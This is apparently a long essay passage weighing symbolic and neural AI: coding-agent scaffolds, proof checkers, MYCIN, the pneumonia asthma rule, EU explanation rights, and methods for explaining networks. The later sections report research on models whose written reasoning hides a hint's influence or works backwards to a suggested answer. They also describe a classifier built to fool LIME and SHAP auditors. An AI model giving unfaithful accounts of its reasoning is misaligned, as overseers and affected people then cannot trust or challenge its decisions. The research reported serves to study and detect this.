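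This is very different from an expert system such as MYCIN, whose rules contained all its knowledge about bacteria. The branches in print.ts contain nothing about why a till might add up wrongly. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis in which only about 1.6 per cent of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic, and the rest is supporting machinery such as safety controls. That count leaves out the network's weights, which hold the knowledge of programming, so it doesn't support Marcus's case.

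### With and without the symbolic part

A better way to decide which part of a system deserves credit is to remove one and see how performance changes. DeepMind's table shows this comparison for AlphaGeometry, where both parts mattered. Claude Code has two symbolic parts to test, the elaborate program around the model and the ability to run code at all.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the elaborate program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop that takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. When METR resampled the results many times to see how much depended on luck, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. OpenAI's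 rival program Codex beat METR's own, more complicated loop in only 14.5 per cent.

METR's tasks had no human user to answer questions, and companies design these programs mainly for people who check in on the work. But other comparisons gave similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the program around a model changed the share of tasks solved by at most eight percentage points, though the amount of text processed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed one coding agent, Qwen Code, through 35 releases with the model held fixed. The agent solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the test tasks, with no significant upward trend (Vaughan 2026, *Don't Blame the LLM*). Barbaste and colleagues found that the reported scores of an agent with roughly 100 lines of code were in the same range as those of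 programs a thousand times larger, although the developers tested them at different times with different models.

The best evidence on the other side is Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which studies general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. With Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the choice of program changed accuracy by 14 percentage points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. But the better programs hardly resemble classical AI. In one, the model writes a plan and then carries it out, and in another, copies of the model plan, act and review the work. The symbolic part only determines the order of these steps. The simplest program also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of the difference.

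None of these studies tested the model without its tools, so they provide little evidence about Marcus's other claim, that calling code matters. An older paper, *PAL* (Gao and colleagues, 2022), compared a language model that worked out arithmetic word problems in words with the same model writing a short program for a computer to run. On ordinary school problems, writing programs raised accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, the model's accuracy fell to 23 per cent when it worked in words, but only to 61 per cent when it wrote programs.

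In both versions, the network had to understand the same stories. The gain came from the exact arithmetic, and it was large only when the arithmetic was hard. Newer models calculate much better in words, so the size of the gain is out of date, but the method is the right one. The evidence supports Marcus's claim that running code helps, but not his claim that a large rule-based program makes Claude Code good.

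### Does any program count?

Part of the dispute is about what counts as symbol manipulation. In his 2022 essay, Marcus described symbols as "basically just codes" and symbol manipulation as operating on them with something like algebra, logic or computer programs. He pointed out that a word processor does this. By that definition, every neural network is a hybrid, because ordinary software trains and runs it.

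That would include GPT-3, which Marcus used in the same essay as an example of what is wrong with deep learning. Given a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. If GPT-3 and Claude Code both count as neurosymbolic, calling Claude Code neurosymbolic doesn't explain why it is better.

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code that runs a network makes it a hybrid. Belle and Marcus themselves ask in a footnote whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver (a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true), but they leave the question open.

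A more useful definition would count a system as neurosymbolic only when its symbolic part does some of the reasoning that the network would otherwise have to do. AlphaGeometry's engine does this, and so does a Python program that adds up a column of figures, but code that limits how often a user can send messages does not. On this definition, Claude Code is still neurosymbolic whenever it uses a program to work something out, but the 3,167 lines are mostly irrelevant to that classification.

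### Pencil and paper

Browning and LeCun focus on whether the capacity for symbols has to be built in or can be learned. They describe Marcus as holding that symbol manipulation is innate, and that words and numerals derive from it. On the opposing view, people invented symbols to coordinate with one another, and learned to calculate in their heads through practice with language and mathematics. Browning and LeCun thought that a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck. They didn't oppose research on hybrid systems, but noted that people had been trying them since the 1980s without finding a decisive solution.

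*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* points out that connectionists described the use of external symbols in 1986, in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The chapter argued that people are not especially good at logic but are very good at recognising patterns, so they write a problem down and break it into steps whose answers they can see, as a child does with long multiplication. The essay argues that a language model using a program or a proof checker is doing the same, and that the symbol system is a tool, not the intelligence itself.

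This describes coding agents well, since the network chooses the steps and the outside program carries them out exactly. It also explains why their success is weak evidence about the mind, since calculators help people whether or not people think in symbols. But the usefulness of hybrids isn't a connectionist victory either, despite the 1986 chapter. Hinton and LeCun were dismissive of hybrids in the years before tools became standard equipment for language models, and Marcus's judgment on that engineering question was better than theirs.

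DeepMind's Olympiad results suggest that a network sometimes does better with fewer symbols. In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, even after people had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025, a version of DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of six in ordinary language within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. One was a geometry problem, which it solved without a logic engine. The problems were different and the 2025 model had another year of development, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing Lean. But the 2025 result shows that contest proofs no longer require a symbolic engine, contrary to what Belle and Marcus's argument suggests.

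The result also fits *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods which can use more computing power eventually overtake them. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Sutton was criticising handwritten expertise, and the two general methods he recommended were learning and search. Search is one of the oldest symbolic techniques, although people often cite the essay against symbolic AI. AlphaGeometry's rules about triangles are handwritten expertise, but his argument applies much less to a proof checker, because it contains the rules of logic and hardly any guidance on how to find a proof.

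### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker is a fully symbolic system because it accepts or rejects each step by its form alone. For example, one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as a = 2m and b = 2n, so that a + b = 2(m + n). The proof checker Lean accepts a formal version of this proof. If a language model wrote a + b = 2mn instead, Lean would reject that step, however persuasive the surrounding explanation.

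Checking guards against mistakes much better than the voting that let small models complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, whereas a checker can pick out a right answer that is rare. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of proving a step correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With each step checked, a proof can run to thousands of steps without errors building up.

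The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why such checking matters. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a colleague checking it found a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair it. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, funded for five years, to put a modern proof into Lean. Lean accepts a proof only when every step is filled in, so it would catch a gap like the one in 1993.

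A proof checker gives the same protection whether a person or a network writes the proof. If several AI agents each write a part, nobody has to trust them, including the other agents. Without a checker, experts would have to read everything the agents produced. This is the clearest case of a gain that comes from symbols, and it doesn't depend on how the agents reasoned. Checkers also help with training by supplying the right-or-wrong signal that reinforcement learning needs, as they did for AlphaProof.

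People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. A careless formalisation of Fermat's theorem that allowed zero would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If one required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no such n exists. For Fermat's theorem, checking the statement takes a few lines of reading. It is harder for software, because the checker needs an exact description of everything the program should do. A claim such as "Ann is a strict teacher" has no exact statement to check.

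## Are symbolic systems easier to explain?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as poor. The customer wanted to know how the assessment had reached that result. Critics of neural networks have long argued that people can answer this kind of question about a symbolic system but not about a network.

Suppose the assessment used the rule "if a customer has left two bills unpaid in the past year, refuse the contract". The customer could check the facts and perhaps produce a receipt for one of the bills, or accept the facts and argue that the rule is unfair because one of the bills was for three euros. If a neural network made the assessment, the equivalent explanation would be a long list of weights and the calculations that use them, which would be accurate and complete but leave the customer with nothing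 to dispute. Belle and Marcus count this among the main limitations of neural networks. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who can't see the reasons for a decision can't challenge an unfair or mistaken one.

### Asking MYCIN why

The designers of the expert system MYCIN thought doctors would be more likely to accept its advice on infections if it could explain its reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it did so. MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish the organism's identity, then for ways to check whether the conditions of those rules were met, and so on until it had to ask the doctor for information. It recorded every step in a tree.

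In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to use, in this case rule 37. MYCIN had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result from a staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection elsewhere, rule 37 gave evidence of strength 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, that the organism belonged to a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again brought up rule 3, one step further up the chain of reasoning, which used the family to identify the organism.

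The HOW command moved down the tree instead. MYCIN cited rule 27 when the doctor asked how it knew about the oxygen. When asked about the staining test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran, so these explanations were faithful, meaning that they described what produced the result. The program could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the condition that failed. For instance, the rule for the bacterium *Neisseria* required a round organism, so it couldn't apply to a rod-shaped one. People wrote all the rules from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so nobody had to write a separate explanation for a new rule.

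### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and reported in a 1983 article that they were not enough. The edited version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither fact was in the rule or anywhere else in MYCIN. If a doctor asked why MYCIN needed a child's age, it could cite the rule but not justify it.

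The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline can cure. A doctor who knows that the danger is discoloured teeth will prescribe the drug, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would cause minor harm or kill the child.

Clancey found other gaps. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order in which it considered possibilities. Some rules applied only to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The rule writers included the age limit because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, but nothing in the rule distinguished this assumption from a medical criterion.

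MYCIN could therefore explain how it had reached a conclusion, but not why anyone should believe the rules behind it. A symbolic system can give the second kind of explanation if someone writes it in. Clancey built a program that linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholics tend to breathe in secretions that carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs, and that their defences are weak. But each reason can itself be questioned, and explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires chemistry. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help readers understand why somebody wrote a rule, but they don't prove it correct.

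### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one data set, a network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each fact about the patient one weight. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

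Another program in the project was less accurate but learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they decided that the pattern in the records was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that lowered their risk.

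The researchers were sure that the network had also learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected it because they could not find out what else was wrong with it. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received extra care too. They chose logistic regression for use on patients because, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

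Later work justified the researchers' caution. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on one of the old data sets, and in it chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. They suspect the same cause, early and aggressive treatment. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and believes that the 1990s network had learned these patterns too. The readable rules of the 1990s had exposed one fault in the data but didn't include these patterns. The rules were a separate model, so they could miss things the network had learned.

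Caruana also points out that an insurance company predicting its costs should use the asthma pattern, since asthmatics will probably go on receiving the same care. The pattern is dangerous only because the hospital plans to change that care, and no one could learn this from the model alone.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can read instead of an unreadable one with a separate explanation. The explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model.

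Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1 per cent of these wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. According to Rudin, a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests just as accurately, and a judge could easily see what it leaves out.

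Rudin also called it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her argument is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Reading the results helped far more than the choice of method, because the team could then find and correct errors in the data. In the end, simple models predicted best.

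The pneumonia study offers a more direct test. Caruana and colleagues' new model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, and from some pairs of facts:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other measurements add nothing, the score is at least about −0.85 and the risk is at least about 30 per cent. A doctor who disagrees with the graph for asthma can redraw or delete it without changing the others.

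Caruana and colleagues compared this model with four others on pneumonia and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Graphs for single facts | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Graphs for single facts and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
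| LogitBoost (many small models combined) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model did as well as the unreadable ones on both tasks, which supports Rudin. But logistic regression, the older readable method, was clearly behind on the second task, so a readable model can match the others only if it is well designed. The pneumonia data were also the easier test, since networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on them by only about 0.02. The larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, came from a different data set, on which Caruana and colleagues didn't try their model.

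The claim is weaker for images and text, because the inputs have no meaning by themselves. "If pixel 117 is dark and pixel 203 is light, then the picture shows a cat" is an explicit rule, but nobody could judge whether it is sensible. Rudin accepted that readability is much harder to define for images, but maintained that designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Even Belle and Marcus concede that a system built purely from expert knowledge is unlikely to cope with such data unless a neural network does most of the processing. No readable model can hold a conversation or write a program as language models do.

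### Can people explain their own judgements?

Geoffrey Hinton has argued that regulators should not insist on explanations, because people can't explain how they do most things either. In 2020 he asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients but can't explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. Yann LeCun took a similar position in a public debate with Caruana in 2017. On this view, people should judge a system by how well it performs in tests.

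Clancey's experience with doctors supports the first half of this argument. When his team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they evidently weren't reporting steps they had gone through. Some explanations were useful but false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists later rejected that account, but it still helps students remember the sign.

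The second half of the argument fails in the pneumonia case, because the mistaken model would have done well in testing. Suppose the test records contain 100 asthmatics, all of whom went to intensive care, and five of them died. A model that gives asthmatics a 5 per cent risk matches the records. If 30 of them would have died at home, the hospital needs a model that gives them a 30 per cent risk, but that model would look badly wrong when tested. More records from the same hospitals would strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong model.

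Hinton's surgeon differs from the pneumonia case because a cure rate measures what happens when the surgeon operates. The hospital could have obtained a similar figure only by sending some asthmatics home and counting the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that altering patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. So testing can replace explanation when the tests match how people will use the system and mistakes during testing are tolerable, which is often true of translation or chess but was not true of pneumonia.

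Reading a model has limits too. The doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have missed a false rule that sounded sensible. In the newer model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues saw both jumps on the graph but could only guess at the causes, such as retirement or doctors treating the very old differently.

### When there are too many rules to read

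Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, so they did not try to inspect it graph by graph, as they could with the pneumonia model. Instead they looked at the predictions for three patients and the six largest contributions to each. For one patient, the largest came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. They thought fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient.

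A large rule base is similar. A program like MYCIN can list the handful of rules behind one conclusion no matter how many others it holds, which is an advantage over a network. But predicting what it will conclude about the next patient, or making sure that it contains no other asthma rule, would require reading all the rules and working out how they interact. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. Claude Code's 3,167-line function of nested conditions is completely explicit, and programmers still find it hard to follow.

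Size and meaningful inputs therefore matter more to how easily a system can be explained than whether it is symbolic. Logistic regression does the same calculation as a single unit in Rumelhart and colleagues' networks, so the readable model the pneumonia project chose was in effect a neural network with one unit. People can understand it because it has few weights and each applies to a fact that doctors recognise.

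### What the law requires

European law already gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Austrian phone customer relied on this right, and the EU's highest court ruled on the case on 27 February 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can tell which personal data it used, but it need not hand over the algorithm. If the company objects that the information contains a trade secret, a court or data protection authority weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on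 credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Anyone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text.

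In July 2026 the European Union published amendments that postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. If a rejected job applicant invokes Article 86 today, the employer might reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and it is unclear whether the employer would be right.

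Neither law requires a model that people can read. A bank may use a network with a billion weights if it can give customers an explanation that meets the standard. A list of the weights would not meet the court's standard, because customers could not use it to challenge a decision. The bank therefore needs a reliable way to find out which facts about a customer led to a refusal.

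## Can a neural network's decisions be explained?

A bank that uses a neural network to refuse a loan can find out in several ways which facts about the customer led to the refusal. It can apply a separate method afterwards, which gives a post-hoc explanation. If the network is a language model, the bank can read the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. With much more work, researchers can trace the calculation inside the network.

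### Sharing out a score

Feature attribution is a common kind of post-hoc explanation that gives each fact about a customer a share of the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below zero on this formula, with income in thousands of euros:

score = 0.5 × income − 10 × unpaid bills

A customer with an income of 30 and two unpaid bills scores 0.5 × 30 − 10 × 2 = −5. The average customer, with an income of 40 and one unpaid bill, scores 0.5 × 40 − 10 × 1 = 10. The lower income accounts for 0.5 × 10 = 5 points of the 15-point gap, and the extra bill accounts for the other 10.

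These shares add up to the whole gap, a property called completeness. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, extend the idea to networks, where facts can interact. Suppose a score rises by 6 only if a customer has both a steady job and a guarantor. The job gets no credit if we add it first and all 6 points if we add it second. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the job and the guarantor get 3 points each.

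Customers also want to know what they could change, and completeness doesn't help with that. Imagine three networks that score people by income alone:

| Income | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A customer with an income of 30 scores 5 in all three networks, which is also each network's average score, so income gets a share of zero in each. But a pay rise would make no difference in network A, help in network B and hurt in network C.

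Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and that treat each input separately whenever the inputs don't interact, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For any reasonably flexible kind of network, someone who sees only the shares these methods assign to the inputs can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether raising an input would raise the score. One team studying clinical trials made the mistake of taking SHAP values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on patients' survival.

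A theorem about the worst case might not matter for ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing.

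Their alternative is to run the network many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real response to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray over 90 per cent of the time, if the network's output can't change too abruptly. The bank's task is easier, since it can rerun the application with one unpaid bill instead of two and tell the customer whether the answer changes.

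*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input its own share of the credit can fail even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated. Giving a share to a whole group of inputs avoids the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that with language models, someone also has to decide whether to credit words, sentences or whole documents, and whether to explain one token or the entire answer.

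### Explanations that ignore the network

Many methods explain a network's decision about an image with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

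The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, but plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative shares soon bore no relation to the original, but the bird's outline was still visible, so a viewer could easily have missed the difference. Adebayo and colleagues got similar-looking pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a neural network.

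They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Some of these networks' maps still looked plausible. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

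Someone can also deliberately make an explanation mislead. A method called LIME makes many altered copies of a customer's record, runs the network on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP also relies on altered records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found that a program can tell these records from real ones. Using data on 6,172 American defendants, they built a classifier that judged real people entirely by race but judged altered records by a meaningless made-up feature.

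Before the trick, LIME's explanation for one defendant gave race a weight of −0.42 and the made-up feature a weight of zero. Afterwards, race had a weight of zero and the made-up feature had a weight of 0.42. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 per cent. SHAP was harder to fool when the researchers used two made-up features.

An honest bank has no reason to do this, but a regulator also has to check dishonest ones. The trick works because the explanation depends partly on how the network treats cases unlike the customer's, which is also why Integrated Gradients and SHAP can mislead even when nobody is being dishonest. Rerunning an altered application is safer if a real customer could have submitted the altered version.

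### Asking the model

A language model can describe its reasoning in words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such an account is faithful only if the answer depends on the steps it describes and those steps include everything that critically influenced the answer. An account can meet both conditions without describing every calculation.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers usually add a hint to the question. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. One model correctly chose the Mississippian culture, but switched to the Hohokam when the question began by saying that a Stanford professor thought that was the answer. In one response, it wrote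 that the Mississippian culture seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and didn't mention the professor.

Chua and Evans counted only cases where a model switched its answer to the hinted one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the influence of a professor's hint 59 per cent of the time, while its non-reasoning counterpart did so 7 per cent of the time. When the hint was a black square beside the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 described it 25 per cent of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer gave the question as the reason.

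Chua and Evans suspect that training explains the gap. Developers often train ordinary chatbots with a reward model, which scores the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that hid the hint. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly on whether its final answers were right, so its training gave less reward for reasoning that merely looked good.

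Tests of DeepSeek-R1 have given very different results. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues describe, it acknowledged a planted answer about 39 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) found a rate of 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, probably because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, though the model may also have changed. Across 12 models with public weights, he found rates from 40 to 90 per cent, with no clear link to size. The average was 70 per cent, or 83 per cent when the same responses were judged another way.

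The kind of hint also mattered. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a hint 79 per cent of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 per cent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Most of these acknowledgements were in the reasoning, which users may never read. By a rough count of keywords, the hint appeared in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but 28.6 per cent of the final answers.

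In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account, since any explanation in words has to compress a huge calculation. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts counted as unfaithful under the hint test. But when they replaced those texts with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model. So the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

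They also sampled many responses to each question. When one model answered a question 16 times, at least one response mentioned the professor almost 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because 16 responses would produce a figure of about 88 per cent even if only one response in eight mentioned the professor, and a customer gets only one explanation. More responses hardly helped when the hint was a black square or hidden in the question's formatting. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but a refused customer needs to know the deciding factor, and an incomplete account may omit it.

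### When the written steps matter

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a task's difficulty affects whether the written steps influence the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that models rely more on their steps when a problem takes more computation or when they have been specially trained to reason, and that large models without such training tend to bypass the steps. This fits the results on joining facts, where models often had to write down the name of Bill's teacher before they could find her school. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

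Even in mathematics, the steps a model writes can differ from the calculation it performs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which studies school arithmetic problems whose steps a program can check, warns that a right answer doesn't show that the steps before it form a valid derivation.

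One remedy is to have the model translate a question into a short program and let a computer run it. The program then accurately shows how the answer followed from the translation, as MYCIN's rules did for its conclusions. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended questions, which nobody can translate into code. The translation also needs checking, because a neural network produces it.

Reading the reasoning is still useful for catching problems, such as a model writing that it is following a leaked answer key. Reasoning that mentions no problem is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers that use written reasoning and estimated that 21.7 per cent depend on it being a true account of the model's calculation.

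### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway roughly estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another computes the last digit of the sum, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

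When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5 and carrying the 1, which is the method children learn at school. Barez and colleagues count this as an unfaithful explanation because it leaves out the parallel pathways. But the model wrote the explanation after answering, so unlike the reasoning in the hint tests, it couldn't have influenced the answer.

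To find such pathways, researchers first need parts of the network with a clear meaning. Single units rarely have one, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units can represent three concepts if the concepts rarely occur together. The units' activity could be (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for arithmetic. Neither unit stands for a single concept, but each concept has its own direction, which researchers call a feature.

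A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns these directions from millions of the first network's internal states. It tries to rebuild each state as a sum of features while using as few as possible, by reducing

(difference between the state and the rebuilt state)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ sets how much it costs to use features. If the two units have activities −1 and 1.74, the state is French at strength 2. It is also French at strength 3 plus bridges and arithmetic at strength 1 each, since the three patterns cancel when added together. The total strength is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the simpler description. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. McCoy and colleagues mention one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model keep returning to the bridge.

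A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a transcoder, a related kind of network that uses features to reproduce what some of the model's layers do, not just their states. They then measured how much each active feature adds to later ones and drew the result as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model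 itself and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Tracing can also show that a model's written reasoning is false. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which a prompt gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggestion, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

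### How much the circuits explain

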